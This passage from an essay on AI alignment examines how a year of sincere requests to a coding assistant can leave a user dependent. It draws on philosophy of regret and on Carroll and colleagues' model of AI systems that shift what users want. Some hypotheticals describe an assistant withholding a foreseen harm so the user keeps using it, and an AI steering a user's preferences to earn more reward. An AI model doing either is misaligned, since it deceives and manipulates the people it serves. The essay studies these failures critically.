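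Suppose half of the possible answers to a prompt are disempowering, and a preference model picks the best of N answers drawn at random. If it always ranked disempowering answers last, it would pick one only when all N were disempowering, which happens with probability (1/2)^N, or about 3% when N is 5. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the share would stay at one half however large N became. The standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, was much closer to the second case. The share of disempowering answers did not change substantially as N grew. Training on such a model would probably not make the problem much worse, despite the concern raised by the thumbs-up ratings, but it wouldn't do much to reduce it either.

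One of the invented users has a report due at five. It is past one, he is tired and hasn't eaten, and he asks the AI to "just decide for me". One answer tells him to eat something now, take ten minutes away from the desk and then work for 45 minutes. A second answer also tells him to eat and then go back to the report, but leaves the choice with him and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first answer at 0.838 and the second at −0.139.

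It is hard to fault the preference model here, because the man asked for a decision and got a sensible one. If he asks for one every afternoon for a year, he may lose the habit of organising his own day, but this exchange doesn't show whether he will. Sharma and colleagues also found that their automatic grader sometimes graded answers with identical advice differently depending on whether the AI had added a phrase such as "you know best", so the test partly measured wording. A polite phrase that returns the decision probably does little for someone who will ask the same question again the next day.

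### What a single conversation leaves out

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, so they could not track effects that build up over months. They counted regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and they note that people may feel regret later without telling the AI. Their figures for actual harm are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The programmer would not have appeared in the figures, because the first filter removed pure coding conversations and all 4,600 of her requests were for code. Even without the filter, each request would have looked harmless. The larger model graded dependence by what happens when the AI is unavailable, and she didn't know that herself until her week at the client's office.

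The definition might also exclude her. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only when the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars once one has GPS doesn't count. The programmer arguably qualifies, because she valued being able to work alone and can no longer act on that value. But no transcript recorded that she valued it.

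### No regret, and harm all the same

Among the users who took on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, some ended relationships, lost money or ran into legal trouble. Most of them went on believing and expressed no regret, and conversations of this kind got better ratings than average. They were also more common than regretted actions, at 0.048% of conversations. (The comparison is a little unfair, because for beliefs the definition did not require regret.)

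Claude had served these users badly, so their case involves a different failing from the programmer's, but in both cases a person has to notice a loss before she can regret it. If the client with the strict security rules had hired another firm, the programmer would have finished the year with the same abilities and no regret. Her case would then no longer meet the conditions that define the pattern, although the only difference would be one missed business trip. This is a good reason to care about endorsement on reflection, which depends on what she would think if she knew the facts, and to treat what she actually feels as evidence about it.

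Knowing the facts may not be enough if her wants have changed to suit them. Philosophers call a want an *adaptive preference* when it has shrunk to fit what a person can get. Jon Elster made the idea well known in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In her third year, the programmer might have read the log and know what she can't do, but say that writing code by hand is drudgery and that she was never really suited to it.

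She may be right. People do discover that they dislike things they once hoped to be good at, and the senior engineer who moved into management was content to let her coding go. One way to tell would be for an employer to offer the programmer three paid months to learn what she had missed. If she found that she wanted them badly, her contentment had depended on thinking it was too late. If the offer bored her, her taste has probably changed.

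### Regret, and no harm

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and regret a year that was beneficial overall. In the invented worked example, a task was worth 7 to the programmer before she had the assistant. When the later loss from each request was 2, she did best by always asking, and her tasks were then worth 8. But a task done alone at the end of such a year would be worth only 5. During the week at the client's office, she would compare that 5 with the 7 she remembered and conclude that the year had harmed her, although she had gained over the year as a whole. She would notice the loss all at once, but the gain had come in small amounts that she had long since stopped noticing.

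Hindsight can also make a decision look bad when the person was only unlucky. If a worker who relies on AI tools loses her job because her employer goes bankrupt, and the only firm hiring nearby forbids them, she will wish she had practised more without them. Her regret doesn't show that her choice was wrong, because this outcome was very unlikely when she made it.

Or her taste may change in the other direction. At 30 she falls in love with programming small devices by hand, which had never interested her, and she regrets the practice she missed at 24. Her regret is sincere, but she is judging the year by a desire she didn't have at the time. The programmer in the original case is different, because she had always wanted to be able to work alone.

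People also use "regret" for two attitudes. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) separates wishing, all things considered, that one had acted otherwise from merely recognising that something about the choice was bad. Only the first is a verdict on the choice as a whole. The programmer might miss the skill she never gained and still not wish she had spent the year differently, if the finished projects won her a promotion she values more.

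### Why being glad later doesn't settle it

Harman's main subject is being glad of a choice later, the opposite of regretting it. One evening she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and took this as a reason to work. Nearly everyone reasons like this, and it usually seems sensible.

She then considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and be glad she had it, but she should still wait. Her later gladness wouldn't show that having the baby at fourteen was a good decision, even though it would be neither foolish nor based on false information.

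The reasoning seems to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be no worse at knowing and judging things by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is fairly plausible, because the truth doesn't change and a future self who knows at least as much is a kind of expert on it. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends on whom a person loves and who she has become, so it can change once the girl has a child she loves.

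If the girl waits, she will have a different child at 25, love that one, and be glad she waited. The reasoning therefore recommends both options, and this contradiction may be its only flaw. Harman replies by weakening the conclusion, so that being glad later shows only that a choice is reasonable. Two options can both be reasonable, so the contradiction disappears. But the argument still approves of having a baby at fourteen, which Harman thinks would be unreasonable.

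Harman accepts that expecting to be glad of a choice is normally good evidence for it. But that evidence can be defeated if the gladness would be unreasonable, if it would come from misleading evidence or from love for someone, or if it would arise because the person could no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been. The last case fits AI use best. In another example, Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others would call her laziness, but she knows that the army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and that she would come to value the change. Likewise, a programmer who spends ten years directing AI systems may be unable to identify with the person she would have been if she had written the code herself. She will be glad of those ten years, but her gladness isn't good evidence that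 she was right to start.

Harman's central case is more contentious. Parents decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby, and later love the adult whom deafness helped to shape and are glad of their decision. Harman argues that their later preference is reasonable, although she thinks the implant would have been better. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doesn't accept that it is worse to be deaf, but agrees that later gladness can't justify the decision. Howard's reason is that anyone who justifies it this way is looking at only one future.

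Howard gives the example of an old French circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown later blessed his father for it on television. His gratitude does little to justify what his father did, since he would presumably have grown up to be grateful for sound legs too. Howard concludes that future attitudes can help to justify a decision made for someone else, but only when they come from all the relevant possible futures. An assistant that refused to write the programmer's code on the grounds that she would one day be thankful would be making the father's argument in a much milder form.

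### Does the same hold for regret?

Harman leaves part of this question open. She considers the principle that a person should do something if she will reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not having done it. None of Harman's examples counts against this principle. It would fail if there were "reasonable aversions", experiences that make it reasonable to wish one had not made the best choice, just as love can make it reasonable to be glad of a choice that was not best. Harman tries to build a clear case from torture, in which she must undergo it to save her child, but finds that she could not reasonably regret undergoing it.

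Regret deserves somewhat more weight than gladness, because people tend to grow attached to the lives they have, which makes them glad of choices they should not have made. Someone who regrets a year despite that attachment has probably noticed a real problem with it.

The programmer regrets the year in which she asked for finished code, but the principle also requires that she would not have regretted the alternative. If she had written everything herself, she might have missed her deadlines, lost the job in March and regretted that instead. Some people will be sorry whichever way they choose, just as the girl will be glad whichever way she chooses. Howard's advice to look at all the relevant futures applies here too, so the comparison should include a year in which the programmer asked the AI mainly for explanations, as some participants did in the experiments on learning. She might then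 have kept her job and learned a good deal.

### Three judges of the same year

Endorsement on reflection leaves open who does the reflecting. The programmer could deliver a verdict at three different times.

Before the year starts, somebody could tell her what gains and losses using the AI will add up to. At that point, using it has not yet changed what she wants, and she isn't tempted by the next task because the gains and losses are all still in the future. But she has only a description to go on. She doesn't know what it is like to finish three projects in the time one used to take, and she may misjudge how much she will mind being helpless without the AI.

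At the end of the year she knows both from experience. But over the year she may have come to want less, or she may give one bad week too much weight.

She could also give her verdict after some months without the AI. By then, a desire that had faded but not disappeared would have had time to return, and she would know how hard the skill is to learn, which she could only guess at before. A few days would be too short, because she would mostly be annoyed at having lost a useful tool, as some participants in the fraction experiments may have been. After a very long break, she would have grown attached to working by hand, and her verdict would be no more neutral than a heavy user's.

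A user who gives a thumbs-up has usually not been told what the total will be, lived with it, or been away.

The table shows four versions of the programmer's year. The verdicts are invented, and "for" means she approves of the year as a whole.

| What happened | Before, told of the total | At the end, still using AI | After three months without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | Against | Against | Against |
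| She has decided that coding by hand was never worth learning | Against | For | Against |
| She has moved into product design and prefers it | Against | For | For |
| The year paid off, but the week at the client's office humiliated her | For | Against | For |

In the original case, she gives the same answer all three times. Ignorance beforehand, a bad week at the end or a new attachment after the break could each have distorted one answer, but it is unlikely that all three misled her in the same direction. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the year was bad for her by her own standards. She could still be mistaken, for instance about how well she would have done without the AI.

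When the programmer has decided that coding by hand was never worth learning, her approval at the end differs from her other verdicts. It disappeared once she could learn the skill again, as an adaptive preference would, so it should count for little. The humiliated programmer's regret should also count for little, because she approved of the bargain when she heard the terms and approves of it again now that the embarrassment has faded.

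The product designer is the hard case, because her new preference survived the break. Whether the year was a mistake is a separate question from what she should do now. The programmer who heard the total in advance has the better claim to judge whether it was a mistake, provided that her information was good. She had to make the choice, and, as Harman argues, wants that exist only because of a choice can't justify it afterwards. What to do now is for the designer to decide, based on what she wants and knows today, and she has no duty to go back and learn to write date functions for the sake of someone she used to be.

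So the year can have been a mistake even though she now has no reason to undo it. She likes where she ended up, but she would have refused it beforehand. At the end of the year, the designer and the woman who had merely given up on coding would describe it in much the same way, so asking them wouldn't show which was which.

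## Does judging alignment one request at a time miss the pattern?

The programmer's year was bad by her own standards, and yet her assistant wrote correct code every time she asked. It seems to have been intent aligned on all 230 working days. The argument that it could be aligned all year and still leave her worse off goes like this:

1. An AI is intent aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants.
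2. Whenever the programmer made a request, what she wanted was for the assistant to carry it out.
3. Each time, the assistant tried to carry it out.
4. She regrets the cumulative effect.
5. So an AI can be intent aligned throughout and leave its principal with a total she regrets.

Line 1 is Christiano's definition, and lines 3 and 4 are part of the invented case. The conclusion is hardly surprising if the assistant can make mistakes. Christiano's aligned assistant can buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, so it can presumably also misjudge how a year of finished code affects a person. It would be more interesting if the assistant could be aligned, make no mistakes, and still leave the programmer with this total. Whether that is possible depends on line 2, because she wanted more than one thing when she asked for a date function.

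Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) go further in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, arguing that alignment with what people intend is not enough. Their title makes a general claim about such systems, but one invented year can only show that this could happen.

### What did she want at ten in the morning?

Suppose "what she wants" means only the content of the request. She wants a function that reads dates, and the assistant writes one. Line 2 is then true, the assistant has made no mistake, and the argument succeeds in its more interesting form. But an assistant that understood people this narrowly would be dangerous. A programmer who asks for more disk space does not want to lose the customer records, even if she never mentions them. Christiano also used the word more broadly, explaining in the discussion under his 2018 post that by "want" he meant an idealisation that is hard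 to define. He also counts it as a mistake when an assistant misses a bad side effect because it knows too little about the person's preferences, which would make no sense if only the request counted.

The phrase could instead cover both the request and her standing preferences. At ten in the morning she wanted the date function, and she also wanted to be able to work alone. Line 2 is then incomplete, and the verdict depends on how the assistant weighed the two wants. In the worked example, finished code was worth 3 more to her than writing it herself, and one request lowered the value of each later task by 0.006. If the assistant compares 3 with 0.006, it will write the code every time, even though it considers her standing preference every time. If it adds up the loss over the next 1,000 tasks, it compares 3 with 6 and might explain the function while she writes it. Either way it is trying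 to do what she wants, but counting the loss on only one later task is an error. An assistant that never considered her standing preferences would be trying to do only part of what she wants.

Knowing a person's standing preferences doesn't always settle what to do. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. She has stated both preferences, and an assistant that takes both seriously still has to choose between them.

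Finally, "what she wants" could mean what she wants from the whole course of use, such as a year in which she gets her work done and learns to do it alone. On this reading line 2 is false, because carrying out all 4,600 requests did not give her that year. If the assistant was trying to give her that year and misjudged how, it was aligned but mistaken. If it only tried to carry out the next request, it was not trying to do what she wanted in this sense, even if its code was good.

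This last reading is closest to what she cares about, but it is hard to apply. She formed no view of the year until it was over, so the assistant could not have learned it just by asking. An assistant could also use this reading to refuse her request for the date function, on the grounds that she really wants a different sort of year. Christiano's own examples seem to fit the standing-preferences reading best. On that reading, the programmer's assistant was probably aligned, and the question is whether it made a mistake.

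### What did the assistant know?

If the assistant didn't know what the requests would add up to, Christiano's account would treat its failure as one of competence. Like the assistant with the apples, it made a mistake, in this case about the effects of practice. Ignorance excuses only so much, though, because Christiano expects an aligned assistant to ask about a person's preferences when the answer matters enough to justify the bother. She could tolerate being asked about her career hopes once in the first month, though not twenty times a day.

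Suppose instead that by March the assistant could predict that she would be helpless without it by the end of the year, and it didn't tell her. Christiano wrote that people would ordinarily call it a mistake if someone trying to help a person get what she wants failed to notice or communicate a consideration that would completely change her mind. The assistant may have made that kind of mistake, by assuming that she already knew or would find a warning patronising. But it may also have kept quiet because a warning would make her use it less, and the log would look the same in either case. If that was its reason, it was trying to do something other than what she wants, which is a failure of motive and breaks the case's assumption that it serves her faithfully.

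In the remaining case, the assistant tells her in March that at this rate she won't be able to write a date function by the end of the year, and that she could ask for explanations instead. She understands, but says she has a deadline and asks for the finished code. She does the same for the rest of the year. The assistant has met the standard of intent alignment, since it foresaw the cumulative effect, told her about it and did what she decided. If she regrets the year anyway, the argument succeeds in its more interesting form, in which the assistant made no mistake. Who is responsible for the cumulative effect is a separate question.

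The difficulty returns if the case changes slightly. Suppose that on Sunday she asks the assistant to refuse her requests for finished code during the week, and on Monday she asks for some. She is now in Alice's position. The definition requires the assistant to try to do what she wants, but it does not specify whether that means following Sunday's instruction or granting Monday's request.

### A disagreement about motivation and competence

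People argued about how to classify failures of this sort soon after Christiano published his definition. In the comments under the 2018 post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the definition because it separates building an AI that tries to do what people want, which he called *motivation*, from making it competent enough to succeed. Shah thought motivation was the urgent part because he expected a well-meaning AI's incompetence to cause only small problems.

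Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, found the division useful but disagreed about what was urgent. He thought the division moved crucial problems into the competence half and implied that they mattered less. He listed ways that even "aligned" AIs might unintentionally corrupt human values. They could offer people new temptations that part of the mind can't resist, such as games or social media even more addictive than existing ones. They could also produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong, perhaps at people's request or in a sincere attempt to help.

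Christiano agreed that this was a real problem, but he considered it even further from alignment than other problems in AI safety and wanted people to study it separately, under another name. He guessed that trying to influence how society's values change was perhaps a tenth as cost-effective as working on alignment, partly because most people don't seem to care how their own preferences develop. Dai thought the two risks were comparable in size. They did not resolve the disagreement, though Christiano conceded that a definition should not settle which research has priority.

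Shah replied that a capable AI could learn from the past that many people dislike it when someone takes advantage of their motivational systems, so it should at least have doubts about doing so. History would be less help with new kinds of temptation. He also doubted that a separate technical solution would achieve much. An AI that is trying to do what people want should be able to provide the protection if they would want it on reflection, and if they wouldn't, it is hard to see why they would use the separate solution. Dai answered that engineers could build AI that is at least as helpful with philosophical questions as with technical ones. Its user could then ask whether a technology was likely to corrupt her and how to use it without being corrupted.

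The programmer is an easy case for Shah, because on reflection she does want to be able to work alone. A well-motivated assistant would want to help her do that, but it may not be able to foresee the cumulative effect of her requests. Dai's proposal would give it some of that ability, but the proposal relies on the user to ask, and the programmer didn't know there was anything to ask about.

Her case also gives some reason to doubt that incompetence causes only small problems. Shah was comparing it with risks such as human extinction, and a lost year of practice is tiny next to those. But an assistant's ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a date format or choosing a confusing variable name, don't usually accumulate, and she fixes them as they come up. If the assistant overlooks the later downside of a request, it makes the same mistake 4,600 times in a year, always to her disadvantage,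 and presumably makes it with many other users too.

### Serving short-term preferences

Christiano has also described a type of AI for which the programmer's case is an obvious test. An *act-based agent* serves its user's short-term preferences instead of pursuing a long-term goal for her. He illustrates the range of possible preferences with a chess player who can care about the next move, keeping a bishop, winning the game or living a fulfilling life. Act-based agents serve preferences near the short-term end of this range. One version learns, for instance, that its user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It doesn't pursue a wildly different aim even if that would better serve her long-term values, though it may help her correct what she would recognise as errors.

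Christiano thought act-based agents would be fairly safe even if they misunderstood people, because even a very vague understanding of a user is enough to guess that she would not approve of being killed. In a comment on Arbital, which hosts a copy of the essay, he notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objects to this optimism. Christiano himself acknowledged the drawback that these agents have only as much foresight as their users. He intended them as components of more capable systems that might see further. Without such help, an act-based agent would have been no better than the programmer at predicting how her year would end.

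But short-term preferences include more than the next piece of code. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano writes that he wants AI systems to help him stay informed about their behaviour, avoid unpleasant surprises, make better decisions and clarify his preferences. An act-based agent is supposed to take these standing preferences into account with every act, and one that did would have a reason to tell the programmer about the cumulative effect of her requests.

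In 2019, Dai complained that the idea of short-term preferences was too vague. Christiano seemed to mean something narrow when he argued that an AI serving them would be safe, and something much broader when he argued that it could compete with other AIs. Another reader raised the example of junk food, which people find tasty even on reflection and avoid only because of its later effects. An AI that served short-term preferences might therefore conclude that they want it. Christiano answered that he would rank near-term outcomes by their later consequences. He also explained that by preferences he meant what a person would want on reflection.

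An act-based agent in this sense chooses only its next act, but it judges that act by everything that follows. In the worked example, writing the date function gains the programmer 3 now and loses her 6 later, so an agent that knew both figures would handle the request differently. It could do so without a plan for her year, but both the agent and anyone evaluating it would need to know about the later loss.

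### Two users with the same scores

Evaluators need a way to test whether an assistant is intent-aligned. In *request-by-request evaluation*, they score each response or conversation on its own. In *evaluation over the course of use*, they judge an AI by how weeks or months of use affect the person.

Suppose the programmer has a colleague who started on the same day with the same abilities. The colleague sends the same 4,600 requests and gets the same answers, but he also writes small programs by hand in the evenings because he enjoys it. An evaluator gives every answer 9 out of 10.

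| | Programmer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Score for each answer | 9 | 9 |
| Total score | 41,400 | 41,400 |
| Able to work alone after a year | No | Yes |
| View of the year | Regrets it | Glad of it |

Whether an evaluator adds these scores up, averages them or looks for the lowest one, the result is the same for both people. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the scores alone that the two years ended differently. Stricter marking won't help, because the requests and answers are identical.

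The scores for the programmer and her colleague could differ if they included the later loss from each request. If finished code gives each of them an immediate gain of 3, and the later loss is 6 for her, as in the worked example, but only 2 for him because he practises in the evenings, then each request scores −3 for her and +1 for him. Over the year, her total is −13,800 and his is +4,600.

So an evaluator can score one request at a time and still catch the pattern, but only with information that isn't in the transcript. Researchers would first have to follow people for months and test them without the AI to estimate the later harm from different kinds of request. They could then include these estimates in the score for each response. But if they used one average for everybody, the scores would again fail to distinguish the programmer from her colleague. With an average harm of 4, every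 request scores −1 for both of them.

The method also assumes that the harm can be divided among the requests. If a person loses little by asking for half of her code but a great deal by asking for all of it, the later harm from each request depends on the others, so the evaluator needs the log as well as the answer. And if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right about patterns with no decisive step, in some cases no single request does any later harm but the total is still bad. An evaluator could detect those cases only by assessing use over time.

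Neither kind of evaluation measures motive directly. One assistant might not foresee how the programmer's year would turn out, while another might foresee it and say nothing so that she would keep using it. The log and her regret could be the same in both cases. In a later exchange with another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, Shah accepted that intent alignment can't depend only on the action an AI chooses in one situation, and suggested that it could depend on what the AI would do in other situations.

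An evaluator could base a test on that suggestion. In one session, she gives the assistant the log, tells it that the programmer wants to work alone, and asks it to predict how another year will affect the programmer. In a separate session, she gives it the same material with an ordinary request for a date function. If the assistant predicts the outcome correctly in the first session but doesn't mention it in the second, its silence isn't due to ignorance. It may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that the programmer wouldn't want to hear about it.

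### Whose judgement should count over a year?

An evaluation over the course of use has to value the whole year from somebody's point of view, and the user's point of view may change during the year. Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically, allowing an AI's actions to change what its user wants. At each step *t*, the world is in a state *s*, the user is in a cognitive state *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI takes an action *a*. The action can affect both the next state of the world and her next cognitive state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, which gives the value of a step as she would judge it in that state. The AI tries to maximise the sum of these values over its *horizon* of *H* steps, but calculating that sum requires first choosing which *θ* to use for evaluating each step.

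Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose. To see how they differ for the programmer, suppose she could have an assistant that writes finished code, one that explains while she writes, or none. The invented figures below show what a year of each option is worth from two points of view, taking lost practice into account.

| Judged by the programmer when she | Finished code | Explanations | No assistant |
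|---|---|---|---|
| wants to be able to work alone | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| has decided it was never worth learning | 9 | 6 | 5 |

In the original case, she wants to be able to work alone all year. In a second version, six months of finished code persuade her that it was never worth learning, while explanations or no assistant would leave her wants as they were. The eight objectives then make these choices:

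| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Her wants stay the same | Finished code changes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Explanations | Explanations over one year, finished code over three |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Explanations | Finished code |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Explanations | Explanations |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had at each moment without the AI | Explanations | Explanations |
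| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the AI must not change how her wants develop | Explanations | Explanations |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, about the present step only | Finished code | Finished code |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has chosen as correct | Explanations | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Explanations | Explanations |

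If her wants stay the same, only the myopic objective favors finished code. It counts one step at a time, and at each step finished code is worth 3 more to her. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example about clickbait. A recommender system with a horizon of one step always shows clickbait because it pleases users for a moment, but they then lose trust in the recommendations. A system with a longer horizon would avoid it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

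A longer horizon helps only if the reward reflects the later loss. The programmer would have given good ratings on almost any day before her week at the client's office, so an AI that maximised the sum of her ratings over the whole year could still have chosen to give her finished code.

A longer horizon can also do harm when her wants can change. Under real-time reward, finished code is worth 2 over the first six months, while she still wants to work alone, and then 9 a year once she doesn't. Finished code therefore totals 6.5 after one year, compared with 8 for explanations, but 24.5 after three years, compared with 24. An AI that looks three years ahead gets more reward by giving her finished code until she stops caring about the skill. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple class of cases. If the AI can permanently change what someone wants, and the average reward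 afterwards is higher than any it could get without the change, then changing that person is always optimal with a long enough horizon.

Final reward favors finished code after a single year, because by then she rates that year at 9 and would rate a year of explanations at only 8. An assistant can do well on this objective by making its user easier to please. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard chatbot training on human preferences, in which people judge answers after seeing them. They also list this training under myopic reward, presumably because people usually judge one response at a time.

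Under four objectives, the AI chooses explanations in both versions, but these objectives have problems too. An AI that maximized initial reward would keep steering her towards writing code by hand even if she later moved into product design for good reasons. This objective can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

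Using natural shifts reward requires working out what the programmer would have wanted if she had never had an AI. Constrained real-time reward requires the same information, and it rules out good influence along with bad. For example, it would rule out the explanations if they made her love programming more than she otherwise would have.

ParetoUD, which is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious. The "UD" stands for *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that the AI's behaviour is at least as good as no AI from every point of view the person could come to have. The AI must then choose an option that passes this test and that no other passing option beats from one point of view without being worse from another. Finished code fails because the programmer who wants to work alone values it at 4 and having no assistant at 7. Explanations pass because that programmer values them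 at 8, against 7 for no assistant, and the programmer who has given up values them at 6, against 5. But if the programmer who had given up valued a year of explanations at 4 instead of 6, explanations would fail too, and the only acceptable option would be to have no assistant.

Privileged reward comes closest to endorsement on reflection because it lets someone choose the judge. The programmer who hears about the total before the year begins would be a reasonable candidate, but choosing the judge is still a moral decision that can't be settled mathematically.

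Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing influence that people don't want or are too cautious to be practical. They conclude this even though they assume the AI knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change, which no real assistant does. They remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose wants count. Their model has no direct way to represent a preference about which wants to have. That makes it hard to model the student who keeps reinstalling his chatbot app, because he minds wanting the next reply at all.

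## Who is responsible for the total when each request was sincere?

If the programmer complained about her year to the company that makes her assistant, the company could correctly reply that she consented to all 4,600 requests and that none of them noticeably harmed her. Both claims are true by the definition of her case, but they are about single requests, and she is complaining about their combined effect over the year.

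### Consent to the parts and to the whole

According to an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, nobody wrongs a person by doing what she has consented to. The maxim works well for single acts. If the programmer asks for a date function and gets one, she can't complain about getting it.

Suppose a patient has forty CT scans over several years. Before each scan, the radiographer tells her that it adds about a 1 in 2,000 chance of cancer, and she signs a form. Together, the forty scans add about a 2% chance. She may never have added up the risks, but she had the figures to do so, and it seems fair to say she accepted the total risk. If the radiographer had told her only that each scan was safe, she would have agreed to all forty scans without accepting the 2% risk.

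The programmer is more like the patient who heard only that the scans were safe. To accept her year as a whole, she would have had to know roughly how many requests she would make, that their effects on her skills would add up, how far behind she would be by December, and that she could ask for explanations instead. She knew some of this, since everyone knows that skills take practice. But she had no idea how large the effect would be, and even researchers have only rough estimates. A line in the terms of service about possible effects on skills would not have told her how large it would be.

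Even full information may not be enough for someone to consent to the total. Quinn's self-torturer knows what every setting is like and agrees to each turn of the dial, but he would refuse all thousand turns if offered them together. His consent to each turn therefore can't amount to consent to all of them.

Philosophers mostly discuss whether the self-torturer is being irrational, but somebody is also paying him. Suppose the payer watches him suffer at setting 800 and offers another $10,000, knowing that he would never have agreed to the whole series. It is hard to call the payer blameless, because the payer is getting in small steps what he could not have got by asking outright.

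An AI company could apply the same test to its own product by describing a typical year of use to new users, including the lost practice, and asking whether they would accept it. If most would, the company can fairly say that its users accept the trade-off, although that doesn't show that the programmer did. If most would refuse, and the company knows this, pointing to 4,600 sincere requests is a poor defence.

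### The harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the other half of the defence in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He begins with torturers who each turn one victim's dial a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends up in agony. In the second version, there are a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, and each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's dial once. The victims suffer as much as before, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

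Parfit thought these torturers were obviously acting wrongly, and that two mistakes could keep people from seeing this. One is to ignore effects that nobody can perceive. The other is to judge an act only by its own effects and ignore the effects of the set of acts it belongs to. He later withdrew the second diagnosis, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

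Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people should not ignore acts that each do a tiny harm to a great many others, but found Parfit's three main arguments for this view highly questionable. One is that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice, so imperceptible harms and benefits must exist.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to show that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their effects, can condemn such acts one at a time. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average her purchase leads to one extra chicken. Kagan argues that the torturers' case works the same way. Like Voorhoeve and Binmore, he thinks some turn of the dial must change what the victim feels. A torturer who doesn't know which turn it is should allow for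 a chance that it is his.

There are two main replies. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the expected effect of one act can be far from the average effect. For instance, if the butcher regularly throws out unsold meat, one purchase may have much less than a 1 in 25 chance of changing his order. The philosopher Julia Nefsky (2016) goes further in *Featured Philosop-her*. She thinks that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference, and that in others the chance is practically zero.

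In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) describes the general problem as one in which enough people could prevent serious harm by making a certain choice, although no one person's choice on any given occasion seems to matter. The programmer's year fits this description, with "enough occasions" in place of "enough people". Kagan's approach succeeds easily in the worked example because each request takes a total of 6 from her later tasks, 0.006 at a time. Each request therefore did some harm, although the company could truthfully say that none did noticeable harm. If her real year was more like Nefsky's cases, perhaps no single request did harm.

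This dispute matters much more to one torturer among a thousand, who can blame the other 999, than to the company, which supplied all 4,600 answers itself. The company is like the torturer with one victim, and nobody would excuse him on the grounds that he turned the dial gradually. The company also made one decision about how its assistant should respond to people who ask for finished code, rather than 4,600 separate decisions, and that one decision alone made a large difference to her year.

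If the programmer had used one company's assistant in the mornings and another's in the afternoons, each company could have blamed the other for half of the total, and Parfit's problem would return. But she asked for every answer and got something useful, whereas Parfit's torture victims never asked anyone to turn the dial and didn't benefit from it. His example therefore weakens the claim that small harms don't count, but it doesn't answer the argument from consent.

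### What responsibility for a total requires

It is reasonable to hold somebody responsible for a cumulative effect if they contributed to it, could have foreseen it, could have acted differently, and had a role that made it their business. These conditions apply differently to an assistant that forgets each conversation, an assistant that remembers them, and the developer.

| | Assistant without memory | Assistant with memory | Developer |
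|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | One answer in each conversation | The whole series | The whole series, for every user |
| Foresight | Knows what such requests can add up to, but not that she is making them | Can see her pattern and ask about her aims | Can estimate how often users end up like her |
| Alternatives | Can add a short explanation or ask a question | Can also point out the pattern | Can change training, defaults and memory |
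| Role | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Makes and sells the product |

An assistant without memory is in much the same position as the self-torturer with amnesia. In each conversation it sees one person who wants one date function, and warning everyone who asked for one would be tiresome. It can still follow a sensible general rule, such as explaining any line a beginner might not understand, but it can't reasonably be expected to notice that this is the person's thirtieth date function since Easter.

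An assistant with memory can notice that. It may still not know whether the programmer practises in the evenings, as her colleague does, but it can ask. If it sees the pattern, has good reason to think she would mind, and doesn't mention it, it has failed at something it could have done.

Developers can see the cumulative effect across many users, though they see less of each person. The studies of ChatGPT and Claude conversations show that developers can search millions of records for signs of dependence. They can also pay volunteers to be tested without the assistant. Suppose a developer learns that 30% of beginners who ask mainly for finished code can't manage without the assistant a year later. It doesn't know which 30%, so it can't warn just those users, but it can change what every beginner sees on the first day. Knowing the rate makes the developer responsible for the design, even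 if it doesn't make the developer responsible for identifying each user who will become dependent.

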